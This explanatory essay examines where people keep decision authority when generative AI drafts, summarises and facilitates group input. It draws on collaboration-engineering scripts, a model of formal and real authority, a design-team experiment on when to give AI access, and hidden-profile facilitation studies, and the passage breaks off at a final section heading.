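# Where humans should keep decision authority when generative AI drafts and summarises group input

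## The steps of a group decision and the work given to AI

In group decision-making, several people settle on one course of action. The group may be three designers picking a concept, a committee dividing a budget, or a government that has asked the public to comment on a policy. Members rarely start with a finished list of options. Before anyone votes, someone has to gather the ideas, comments and submissions (the group input), turn them into options, and narrow those to a number that people can compare.

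Generative AI, software that writes text in answer to an instruction, now does much of this preparatory work. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and office products have since added features that sort a team's notes and write up its meetings. Usually AI drafts and summarises, then members prioritise and vote. Decision authority, the right to settle a question for the group, includes settling which options the group considers and how it ranks them. Some of that happens well before the vote, so leaving the last steps to members may not keep all the authority with them.

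### From ideas to a decision

A full group decision has seven steps. The group collects input, drafts options, condenses them, prioritises what remains, votes, decides, and records its reasons. Condensing means reducing many contributions to fewer items by merging, sorting, dropping or summarising them. Voting and deciding are separate steps because a council can treat a public vote as advice and then decide differently, and many teams decide without voting.

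Twenty years ago, researchers in a field called collaboration engineering also divided group work into parts. They wanted methods that ordinary staff could run themselves, because good facilitators, who guide a group's discussion without having a vote, are expensive and tend to get promoted out of the job. *Defining Key Concepts for Collaboration Engineering* (Briggs, Kolfschoten and colleagues, 2006) sorts what groups do into six patterns. The last column below matches each pattern to the steps above.

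| Pattern | What changes for the group | Ways to do it | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | The shared pool of ideas grows | Gather known ideas, create new ones, add detail | Collecting input, drafting options |
| Reduce | Attention narrows to the ideas worth pursuing | Select, abstract, summarise | Condensing |
| Clarify | Members agree more on what the words mean | Describe an idea in other terms | Condensing |
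| Organise | Members see how the ideas relate | Classify under labels, arrange in space | Condensing |
| Evaluate | Members see the relative value of the ideas | Poll, rank, assess | Prioritising, voting |
| Build consensus | More members will commit to a proposal | Measure support, find and resolve disagreements, advocate | Deciding |

Three of the six patterns fall under condensing, and none covers recording the reasons. Briggs and colleagues define summarising more strictly than in everyday use, as capturing the essence of the ideas "without eliminating unique concepts". By that definition, leaving out the one odd suggestion is selection, even if the result is labelled a summary.

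The field's scripts, known as thinkLets, show how people handled this before AI. *Collaboration Engineering* (de Vreede, Briggs and Massey, 2009) reproduces the cue card for one of them, FastFocus. Each member gets a page of brainstormed ideas, and the facilitator asks each in turn for the most important idea that is not yet on the public list. If someone offers an idea that may already be listed, the facilitator asks whether the two are the same. The members therefore decide aloud on every possible merge. The bank ING trained more than 250 staff in a risk-assessment process built from thinkLets, and they ran thousands of workshops with it.

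AI tools now cover many of the steps in the table. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Whiteboard* lists three commands for the Copilot assistant in Whiteboard, the company's shared board for sticky notes. Suggest adds new notes (generate), Categorize sorts notes into coloured groups with headings (organise), and Summarize writes a summary of the board (reduce). None of the three ranks the notes. Cities have similar tools for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes narrowing a large number of proposals to a ballot list as a major challenge "upstream of the vote", and cites software that already classifies, summarises and filters residents' proposals in real budgeting rounds.

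An AI can also take part in the group as a participant. *AI-ThinkLets for Brainstorming* (Schwabe, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the old scripts for mixed groups of people and AI. An AI-ThinkLet keeps the instructions for people and adds a separate setup and script for the software, because a language model lacks the tacit understanding that people bring to a meeting. In the brainstorming version, people hear the question and the time limit and then write until they run out of ideas. The AI receives the ideas so far and is told to analyse their tone, generate several new ones, and pick the one most valuable to the group. The AI therefore does a small part of the selection, and nobody else sees the ideas it discards.

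Schwabe and colleagues tested GPT-4 with six groups of seven students. Groups produced 67.0 ideas on average with the AI and 49.3 without it. The AI wrote 14.5 of the 67.0, so the students also wrote slightly more when it took part. The students rated the AI's ideas lower for importance, and 33 of the 41 surveyed could not tell whether an AI had taken part. Six groups is a small sample, but the division of labour is clear enough. The AI only generated ideas, and the students sorted and rated them. Schwabe and colleagues left the use of AI to organise ideas or run the meeting for future work.

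AI support for recording is more developed. The Facilitator agent in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, writes notes while people talk and lists key decisions and open questions, and any participant can edit the notes. But a list of decisions does not explain why an option disappeared. For that, the group also needs a record of what the AI did. In *From Prompts to Context*, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) observe that work with generative AI often begins with a short prompt and ends with an opaque output. They propose a structured record that links each output to its prompt, task, sources and responsible people. Their demonstration follows one software team, and they claim better traceability but no gain in speed.

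### Who holds the decision

Formal authority belongs to whoever has the right to decide. Effective authority belongs to whoever's choices in fact determine the outcome. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built the standard model of how the two separate (they write "real" for effective). A principal, say a board, has the right to choose a project. An agent, say a manager, investigates and recommends one. The principal learns enough to judge the projects with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed one accepts the agent's proposal, since choosing blind could be worse. That proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the two parties' aims line up. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of informing herself,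 her expected payoff is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

The middle term covers cases where the agent has effective authority. Suppose a committee properly examines one item in ten (*E* = 0.1) and its assistant always has a proposal ready (*e* = 1). The assistant's choice then stands nine times in ten, although the committee could have overruled it each time. If α is 0.8, the committee gets 0.82*B* before costs, compared with 0.1*B* if it acted only on what it had checked itself. Approving proposals without checking them is sensible for busy people, which is why overload and urgency shift effective authority to the agent in the model.

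The agent in the model has his own motives, such as perks or an easier job. This part of the algebra applies to a summarising tool even if it has no motives, because it only requires α to be below 1. That happens whenever the tool sorts or drops material in a way the committee would not have chosen.

The same AI output can carry very different authority depending on the procedure around it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends staff assignments. In one organisation, employees can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations are defaults, and employees must justify departing from them. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that when an automated system makes routine decisions, an executive may have exercised the authority long before,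 by approving the system's objectives and thresholds.

Many organisations rely on sign-off, a person's approval of an AI output before anyone uses it in the next step. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that sign-off is only more than a signature if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or send it higher up. They add that explanations and confidence scores are not enough by themselves. Their framework is conceptual, designed for research teams and not yet tested, but any committee could check whether it meets these conditions. For example, someone who receives a two-page summary of 5,000 comments, with no way back to the comments, cannot inspect the evidence.

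### Help with process and help with content

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways facilitators help groups. Process help structures the discussion by keeping time, managing who takes part and supporting synthesis, without adding the facilitator's own views. Content help contributes judgement, such as a recommendation, an interpretation or new information. The distinction matters for authority because a facilitator who gives only process help should, in principle, leave the choice to the members. Content help openly invites steering, which is a shift in the group's decision caused by the facilitator or summariser.

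In practice, an ordinary task can involve both structuring a discussion and judging its content. Alsobay and colleagues gave their AI facilitator, GPT-4o, no information about the options so that it could only structure the talk. They told it to make sure that everyone was heard and to act as a "scoreboard" of pros and cons. The groups were choosing a host city for a sporting event, and one of the facts in play was that a city is a hub for biotech, which the researchers had classed as neutral. If the AI listed that fact as a pro, it would be adding a judgement. It would also be adding one if it counted two similar complaints as a single con.

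Other systems mix the two kinds of help by design. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) sorts earlier work into four roles for AI. Moderation and facilitation concern the discussion process, mediation reframes what members express to reduce friction, and debating adds arguments to the discussion. A single tool can hold several of these roles at once. Participants in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) filled in a questionnaire rating the same AI facilitator on summarising, encouraging people to share information, and raising alternative perspectives or counterarguments. Microsoft's Facilitator runs the agenda timer and also searches the web and answers questions on request. The label "facilitator" is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI can steer, and one has to look at what it writes to judge that.

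### Four things an AI hands back to a group

Most of what AI writes for groups takes one of four forms, which differ in how much of the original input members can still see.

Members can see the most when the AI drafts options, such as names, designs or plans, because they can compare these with their own ideas. A running summary is produced while the discussion is still going on, so the people whose remarks it condenses are present and can object. The summary also affects the rest of the discussion, and a point it omits may not come up again.

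Larger exercises produce theme counts. A theme is a label for a point that several responses make, and the output is a table showing the number of responses under each theme, as with the UK government's Consult tool. The contributors are no longer present at this stage. A decision-maker sees how many people raised cost, but probably never reads the response that raised it best. Minority views, which only a small share of contributors hold, appear as small numbers or are grouped under "other", whatever their merit.

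AI has the largest role when it writes a single statement to represent the whole group, as the Habermas Machine does with opinions on political issues. Members can accept or reject the statement, but it doesn't list each person's view separately, so it shows disagreement only if the wording includes it.

### How a merge can decide a vote

Nine people tell their council what they want from next year's transport budget. Four want a bike lane, three want more frequent buses and two want cheaper buses. If the ballot lists all three options and each person has one vote, the bike lane wins 4 to 3 to 2. If a summary of the comments merges the two bus options into "better buses", buses win 5 to 4, although nobody's preferences have changed.

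Five of the nine people want something done about buses, and the longer ballot split their vote. Whether the merged ballot is the correct one depends on what the two who want cheaper buses would choose second, which the comments don't show. If both would choose more frequent buses, that option beats the bike lane 5 to 4. If one of them would prefer the bike lane, because a bus every ten minutes is little use to someone who can't afford the fare, the bike lane wins 5 to 4. The summariser who merged the items guessed at a second preference that nobody had asked about, and one person's answer could change the result.

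The voting rule also matters. Suppose the group uses the single transferable vote with one winner. Members rank the three options, and the count eliminates the last-placed option and passes each of its votes to that voter's next choice. The cheaper buses option is eliminated first, and its two votes go to those voters' second choices. Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) proves that, in its setting of party elections, the single transferable vote keeps the same outcome when one of two clones leaves the ballot. Under such a rule, nobody gains by merging true clones. The guarantee does not hold if the options only look like clones to the person writing the summary.

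After "Better buses" wins the merged ballot, the group still has to decide whether to spend the money on frequency or fares. If only the five bus supporters vote, frequency wins 3 to 2. If all nine vote, the four people who wanted a bike lane can swing the result to either option. If nobody asks the voters, the decision falls to whoever writes up the result.

### The argument about the first summary

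Nobody in the bus example needs to have intended the effect, and people worry about AI summaries in general for the same reason. *AI and the authority of the first synthesis*, a post by a practising facilitator on Learning for Sustainability, argues that the first organised account of an issue fixes what belongs together and what to call it. The post adds that AI produces this account quickly and in smooth prose, so it feels more settled than it is. "The categories can arrive already named", and people try to improve the draft when they should be asking whether it frames the issue well. The draft also has no visible author whose point of view they could allow for.

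Human note-takers and chairs have always had the power to shape decisions, as Learning for Sustainability acknowledges. Zheng and colleagues, citing a 1962 political science article, hold that whoever controls the alternatives can shape a decision without any right to approve it. A committee secretary who summarises three different complaints as "transport improvements" is doing the same thing as the AI. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, the difference lies in the volume and speed of contributions, and in how easily AI produces explanations that look complete.

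The power is old, as the reply says, but it can still need a check, and the old checks were partly social. Members knew the secretary and roughly what he or she thought, and they could complain. In FastFocus, group members settled each merge themselves. In Microsoft's *Organize your ideas with Copilot in Whiteboard*, the lead designer presses "Keep it" to adopt the AI's categories for the whole team.

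The same page also describes a "Regenerate" button, which sorts the same notes in a different way. This supports both sides of the argument. It shows that the notes can be grouped in more than one way, so choosing a grouping is a real decision. It also produces an alternative with almost no effort, which no human note-taker could do, and a team that compares two or three groupings is harder to influence through framing than a team with one set of minutes.

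There is little direct evidence on fluency. The post rests on a single case, in which the AI draft helped. A small team writing a strategy was stuck on the way it already organised its work. The facilitator brought in an AI draft and told the team where it came from. The draft widened the discussion, and the team then rewrote it heavily. The facilitator thinks that disclosing the source mattered, and that a group with less time might have accepted the draft too quickly. One question the post suggests for such a group is what the synthesis has "grouped, renamed, smoothed or made more prominent", which the nine transport users could have asked before they voted.

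## Design teams: AI ideas before and after the team selects

A design team faces the same problem as the council, but with more options and less time. It gathers ideas, then screens them by comparing them and keeping only a few. A language model can supply a dozen ideas before or after this screening, and *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the order matters.

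### Five schedules for the same assistant

The researchers recruited 450 students at a large Chinese university in early 2026 and formed teams of three. Two teams dropped out because of technical failures, which left 148. Each team had 40 minutes to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more creative, feasible products. Teams spent the first 15 minutes searching for as many concepts as possible, the next 15 selecting and developing the best ones, and the last 10 checking the result. Members sat behind partitions and could talk only in a team chat.

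The assistant was DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese language model. Huang and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules: AI during search only, during selection only, for the whole session, never, or during search with a warning under every answer. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so they could not pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

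The assistant's answer went only to the member who had asked, and teammates saw it only if that member pasted it into the chat. Its background instructions were to produce as many ideas as possible during search, then to refine ideas, evaluate them and help screen for the best during selection.

Four raters, two from industry and two doctoral researchers, scored every proposal without knowing which teams had used AI. Originality counted for 70% of the score, and appropriateness and elaboration together counted for the other 30%. Each team's result is the average score of the proposals it chose to submit.

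| AI access | Mean rating | Ideas in hand at the screen | Of these, the team's own | Proposals submitted | Submitted text that existed before the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.10 | 22% |
| Search only (early) | 4.88 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.87 | 71% |
| Search only, with warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 2.24 | 51% |
| Selection only (late) | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.63 | 5% |
| Whole session | 4.87 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 32% |

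Teams with early AI access scored 0.36 points higher than teams with late access, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). They scored 0.83 standard deviations higher than teams with no AI. Late-access teams had the same model for the same number of minutes as early-access teams and sent it nearly as many queries (13.8 per team, compared with 14.9), but their 0.13-point gain over teams with no AI could easily be due to chance. Teams with access for the whole session scored about the same as early-access teams.

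The finding that early access to AI beats late access is fairly safe, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The difference is statistically significant under the correction for eight comparisons that Huang and colleagues had registered, but narrowly loses significance under two stricter ones. The advantage of early access over no AI remains significant under all the corrections they applied. The four raters agreed only modestly, though each scored early teams above late ones. They differed more on the gain over no AI, which was 0.78 points according to the industry experts and 0.20 according to the doctoral researchers. With this many teams, a gain of 0.20 can't be distinguished from zero.

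### What the teams did with the ideas

Early access to AI raised the number of distinct ideas from about 4 to about 20. About a third of these ideas reached the submission in some form, the same share as in teams without AI. The teams with early access submitted fewer than three proposals.

Late teams reached the screen with the same four ideas as teams without AI, but only 11% of those ideas appeared in their submissions, compared with 32% for teams without AI. In effect the late teams started again, using 29% of their selection-stage queries to ask for new options, compared with 11% for teams with whole-session access. During that stage both groups had the same assistant, with the same background instructions, for the same minutes. They differed only in whether they had already searched with it. Some of the late teams' requests may have been warm-up, such as pasting in the task, but the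 gap remains (21% against 9%) after dropping each team's first three queries.

Huang and colleagues plausibly suggest that teams with strong proposals use the assistant to develop them because another idea of unknown quality would add little. Teams with few strong proposals would gain more from each new idea, so they would keep asking for more. The late teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in average quality.

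Some of this late material also reached the submission without being shared with the team. Huang and colleagues split the assistant's answers into 8,603 pieces and traced each one into the chat and the submission. Among late teams, 9.6% of the pieces entered the submission without appearing in the chat, the only place where all three members could discuss them. One member, using the assistant, made the decision on these pieces for all three. The figure was 3.9% among early teams. It was higher among whole-session teams, at 11.3% in the selection stage and 29.3% in the final review, when they mostly wanted help with polishing. Raters liked the whole-session teams' work, so a high rating is no evidence that the team as a whole chose what it submitted.

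Even in the early-access teams, which followed the recommended order, members had a narrower choice than it appears. The assistant supplied 18.6 of the 19.8 ideas on the average team's list, so members were selecting almost entirely from AI ideas.

### Why a larger pool helps

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a small model. A team has *n* ideas of its own. An early assistant adds *a* more, and the team keeps the best *k*. A late assistant instead adds *r* ideas after the screen, and the team keeps them without comparing them with anything. Write *M*(*N*) for the average quality of the best *k* ideas out of *N*, and μ for the quality of an average idea. The team shares a fixed amount of development time *B* equally among its proposals, a late assistant adds help worth β, and *h* is the improvement that development brings. The early team's advantage in average quality is then the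 sum of three terms:

- Screening premium: *M*(*n* + *a*) − *M*(*n*)
- Dilution of quality: [*r* / (*k* + *r*)] × [*M*(*n*) − μ]
- Dilution of development: *h*(*B* / *k*) − *h*((*B* + β) / (*k* + *r*))

A simple example shows how much each one matters. Suppose an idea's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so an average idea is worth 0.5. The best of *N* such ideas is worth *N*/(*N* + 1) on average, the second best (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1), and so on. With four ideas, the best three are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.60. With twenty ideas, the best three average 0.905. The difference of 0.305 is the screening premium, which the team gains by choosing from more ideas, even though the ideas are no better on average.

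Suppose the team with four ideas keeps its best three and adds two average ideas from a late assistant. The average quality of its proposals falls from 0.60 to (3 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.56, a dilution of 0.04. With 15 minutes for development, each proposal also gets three minutes instead of five. A late assistant can make up for the lost time if it helps enough with the writing.

Nearly all of the gap between 0.905 and 0.56 comes from the missing pool, and lateness alone does little harm. If the late team had compared the two new ideas with its three and kept the best three, it would in effect have picked the best three of six. Those average 0.71, compared with the 0.60 it started with.

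In the model, teams skip that comparison because it uses up development time, which becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a team compares new ideas only while at least about half of the selection stage remains. After that, it keeps every new idea because it expects some credit for each extra proposal.

The data fit the first term best. Huang and colleagues calculated from the spread of the ratings that choosing from 20 ideas instead of 4 should add 0.46 points. The observed gain over no AI was 0.49 points. The calculation assumes that teams always choose the best idea and that AI ideas are as good as the teams' own, so it can only check the rough size of the gain.

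The two dilution terms have less support. Late teams did not score below teams without AI, and the raters did not mark proposals from before the screen higher than later ones. Either the teams were poor judges of their own four ideas, or the assistant's help with development made up for the loss.

The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of the screen from that of timing, since the screen always fell at minute 15. Teams had less time to develop late ideas, which also came from an assistant instructed to refine. The best evidence against a pure timing effect is that the whole-session teams had the assistant in the same late minutes and did fine.

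### A warning that reduced copying

In the fifth schedule, every answer included a line in bold italics that began "AI serves only as an initial reference point" and encouraged members to discuss the ideas with their team. Teams that saw this warning sent slightly fewer queries, and the share of their submitted sentences that closely matched the assistant's output fell from 65% to 47%. Their average rating was 4.71, compared with 4.88 for early teams without the warning.

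Huang and colleagues conclude that the warning reduced reliance without changing quality, because a team that gets its ideas early already has to screen them. The effect on quality is less certain than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the change in rating runs from a loss of 0.49 to a gain of 0.15, so the warning could have lowered ratings by as much as early access raised them. Warned teams were also not clearly better than teams without AI. The experiment shows that a written warning can make people copy less, but not that it helps them choose better.

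### The scoring rule and the AI judges

Late access to AI appeared not to improve the average proposal, but a late team's best proposal beat that of a team without AI by 0.43 points. Some of that gap is luck, since the highest of four noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of two, but a company that will build only one product may still prefer the late team's list. Early teams still led late teams on best proposals by 0.22 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Late teams scored slightly higher than early ones on the sum of all scores, though not by a reliable margin.

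Even a very small bonus for quantity changes how late AI access compares with no AI. With 0.1 points added to a team's score for each proposal, late access beats no AI by 0.28 points, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Late access matches early access only when the bonus reaches 0.46 points per proposal.

The late teams may have acted reasonably. Huang and colleagues had told all teams that experts would judge mainly creativity and feasibility and, to a lesser extent, quantity, so a team that submitted four proposals had arguably followed its instructions. The main measure, however, gave no credit for the number of proposals. How much an extra option is worth depends on what the group wants, and someone has to decide that before anybody can call one schedule better than another.

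Huang and colleagues also had ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, score every proposal with the same rubric. Both the human and model scores showed that access to AI helped, but the model scores did not show the disadvantage of getting it late. Human raters scored early teams 0.59 standard deviations above late ones, while the models scored them 0.08 below.

One reason for the disagreement is that the models' ratings fell less as lists got longer. Each extra proposal in a submission was associated with a rating 0.18 points lower from the experts and 0.06 points lower from the models. This difference accounts for about a sixth of the disagreement, or about a third when combined with the share of AI-written text and the quality of the writing. The rest arises because the models' ratings did not reflect the lower originality and poorer fit that the experts saw in late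 proposals. On appropriateness, the two panels' team scores barely correlated (0.13).

The AI panel was far more consistent than the human one, with a reliability of 0.91 compared with 0.44. Part of the difference comes from averaging ten judges instead of four, and judges can also agree because they miss the same things. No sales figures or other outside results exist to show which panel was right, but all four people, who often disagreed, leaned the same way on timing. An organisation that used AI both to write and to grade ideas would have concluded from these data that the schedule made no difference.

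### What AI ideas do to people's own ideas

In the early-access teams, the assistant displaced some of what people would have written. The number of members' own ideas in their drafts fell from 3.9 per team to 1.3. Part of the drop may reflect a change in note-taking, since few people write down a rough thought when a tidy version is already in front of them. But other experiments also suggest that AI displaces people's own ideas.

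La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, had 96 students brainstorm in their course groups, some with a GPT-4o "peer" that posted ideas to the shared board. When ideas appeared live, students with the AI peer wrote clearly fewer of their own. When groups worked in rounds and saw other people's ideas only between rounds, students with the AI peer did not write fewer ideas, but their ideas were slightly less original, though chance could just about explain that difference. La Scala and colleagues suspect that a live stream of ideas interrupts people's thinking, and that a very capable partner tempts them to make less effort. Each condition had its own classroom and the students had picked their own groups, so a livelier class could explain some of the difference.

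*Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) also reports that groups produced fewer human ideas when they brainstormed with AI, with no significant change in quality.

An experiment with individuals shows more clearly where the effort goes. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025), 75 people spent ten minutes on ways to reduce food waste, and about half of them could request suggestions from GPT-3.5. Those with AI wrote a median of four ideas of their own, against five for people working alone. A difference of one idea is small for an experiment of this size to detect. Counting the suggestions they copied, the AI group had seven ideas and covered five categories of solution, against three categories for people working alone. Both groups reported similar mental effort. One participant with AI described the session as "less Brainstorming, more likely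 a reading task".

People chose and the machine drafted, as is supposed to happen with AI tools, but only 6 of the 37 people who had AI claimed full responsibility for the shortlist they had picked themselves.

Output doesn't always fall. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, a separate experiment under the same main title, Memmert, Mies and Bittner (2024) tested 58 people with GPT-4. They found that less creative participants produced more ideas with its support, and that originality rose for both less and more creative participants.

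The other worry is that AI makes ideas more alike. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe a two-step process in which the model's suggestions cluster around typical ideas, and reading them then makes it harder for a person to recall others. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, have good evidence for the first step. They compared GPT-4's ideas for cheap products for students with ideas from students. The AI's ideas were seven times more likely to rank in the top tenth by customers' intention to buy, but they also resembled one another more.

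Much of the sameness in AI ideas seems fixable. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied ideas, and that several methods bring the variety close to the human level. A user can pool ideas from different companies' models, ask the model to answer as various imaginary people, or have it list short ideas and then make them bolder and more distinct. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), combining prompting methods produces more varied ideas than people come up with. De Freitas and colleagues report that telling people to diversify their thinking has essentially no effect, so the instruction belongs in the prompt. In Huang and colleagues' study, early access to the assistant helped even though they ran it at a low-randomness setting and did nothing to vary its ideas.

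Evidence is mixed on whether AI makes ideas more alike across many people. VentureBeat's *Gen AI boosts individual creativity at the cost of collective diversity* reports an experiment in which writers with access to AI ideas wrote short stories that readers liked better but that were more alike. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found that people who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection, with no change in individual creativity. In Huang and colleagues' data, teams with AI did not produce submissions detectably more similar to other teams' submissions than teams without AI did. AI can widen the range of ideas within one session and still lead a hundred sessions to similar ideas, so sameness is a smaller risk for a single team than for a company running a hundred teams.

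Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which writers converged on a language model's suggestions if they consulted it before thinking for themselves, but not if they consulted it afterwards. Both groups consulted it before selecting anything. Together with the team results, this suggests that people should write their own ideas first, then bring in the AI, then screen. That is a sensible guess, but none of the five schedules tested it, because early teams had the assistant from the first minute.

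### Whether people have to do the selecting

This experiment supports having AI draft early. It doesn't test whether people should do the choosing, as they usually do, because people chose under all five schedules. The assistant could have helped them, since it was instructed to evaluate and screen ideas during the selection stage, but only about one in twelve queries in that stage asked it to.

The best three of twenty ideas average 0.905 whoever picks them, and an imperfect judge with a large pool can still do better than a perfect judge with a small one. Under the bell curve that Huang and colleagues used to check their model, a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with true quality gets half the benefit of a perfect judge. That judge's two picks from twenty ideas would average 0.82 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.66 for a perfect judge's two picks from four. The two would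 do equally well if the first judge's correlation were about 0.40. The ten AI judges' scores for individual proposals correlated with the human average at between 0.40 and 0.57, so most of them could have screened the large pool and still beaten a flawless team with a small one. This estimate is rough because the models scored finished proposals, not raw ideas, and because the human scores are themselves noisy.

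De Freitas and colleagues list known weaknesses in how people screen ideas. Evaluators mark down novel ideas because of uncertainty, rely more on familiar patterns as the number of ideas grows, and unknowingly develop shared notions of what looks promising when they work in panels. Fluent writing can also raise scores, although Terwiesch and colleagues found no meaningful change in customers' intention to buy when AI rewrote human ideas in its own style. For large sets of ideas, De Freitas and colleagues suggest putting them in a common format, hiding who wrote them, and using AI ratings combined with past expert ratings to decide which ones need careful human review. They would also withhold the AI's reasons, because evaluators check less for themselves when a recommendation comes with an explanation.

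On timing, the AI judges missed the weaker originality and poorer fit that a screen is meant to catch. This counts against letting a model do the screening, and it is a good reason to test an AI screener against experts before relying on it.

The experiment supports the more modest claim that teams should compare drafted ideas before committing to one. For teams that get AI late, Huang and colleagues recommend letting in a new idea only after the team has compared it with the ones it already has. Their model predicts that this would recover part of the loss, but they have not yet tested the recommendation.

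The better argument for leaving selection to people is about authority. Someone has to decide how many proposals to submit and whether breadth counts, and a bonus of a tenth of a point was enough to change the conclusion about late AI. Someone also has to see the options, since Zheng and colleagues' conditions for a real sign-off include being able to inspect the evidence. Two of the three members could not inspect text that went from a private panel into the joint submission. Pasting it into the chat would have taken a few seconds and given them a chance to object.

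## Hiring and site-selection groups: AI summaries of a live discussion

Unlike the design teams' assistant, which answered members privately, an AI facilitator usually posts its running summaries in the group chat, where anyone can correct them. Summarising this way should be one of the safer jobs to give an AI, since the members have the facts and make the decision.

Two large experiments tested whether such a facilitator helps groups choose well. In one, it made no clear difference to the final choice. In the other, the share of groups that agreed on the right answer rose from a third to more than half.

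### Why groups miss what only one member knows

Both experiments used a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) gives an example with three judges and two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 6 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 6 bad |
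| What each judge sees | 2 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 2 bad |

All three judges know A's three faults and B's three merits. Each judge also knows two of A's six merits and two of B's six faults that the others don't. If they vote before sharing what they know, B wins 3 to 0, although A is clearly better. A judge who counts points would switch to A after hearing any three of the eight facts that only the other two know.

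Groups are bad at pooling what their members know. Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups with a hidden profile, where members must combine their separate facts to identify the best option, were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact.

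Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact known to *n* people then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 30% for one person, 66% for three and 83% for five. People's motives widen the gap. Fiedler and colleagues cite earlier findings that people find it socially rewarding to mention things others already know, and prefer to raise points in favour of the option they like. In the example, all three judges start out liking B, so nobody has much reason to bring up A's merits.

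Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups spent most of their time on information that members already had in common. *Making better decisions in groups* gives an everyday example, in which a grant panel of experts from different fields dwells on the applicant's track record because all of them can judge it.

Sharing the facts may not be enough for a group to choose well. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, found that groups sometimes missed the best option even when the group process worked properly. They conclude that any tool for these tasks also has to deal with the limits of individual members.

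### More facts, but no better choice of city

Alsobay and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups of five, some of which had a sixth person as facilitator. Each group had ten minutes to pick one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Ten facts described each city. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. The researchers distributed the facts so that Myloria scored highest on the ones each member received.

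The researchers randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start asking them to share everything they knew. Others had a human facilitator, who was another recruit and not a professional. The rest had GPT-4o as their facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators worked from the same core instructions, and neither had any facts about the cities.

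Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. Neither the opening message nor the human facilitator had a clear effect. GPT-4o seems to have drawn out more facts largely by calling on individual members. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of groups with no help.

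The extra facts did not lead to better choices.

| Condition | Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 31% |
| Opening message | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 23% |

The differences between conditions are small enough to be chance in both columns. The gap between the columns is more interesting. In most of the groups with GPT-4o, the facts in the chat pointed to Eldoron, but fewer than a quarter chose it. Facts about Myloria, which everyone favoured at first, were almost twice as strongly linked to the final choice as facts about Eldoron.

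The researchers chose the +1 and −1 scores, and nobody told the members to weigh all facts equally, so a group that cared more about humidity than about cultural villages made no mistake. But Alsobay and colleagues point out that in earlier studies of such tasks, groups chose the "right" option far more often when everyone had all the facts from the start. The scoring may therefore explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it.

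Invented facts don't seem to be the explanation either. Since the facilitators had no fact sheets, any fact in their messages should already have appeared in the chat. An automatic check of 1,133 messages from human and AI facilitators flagged two exceptions, and both were errors in the check. But the check would miss a fact that the AI left out, or a neutral one that it listed as a pro.

### A facilitator that helped groups agree on the right candidate

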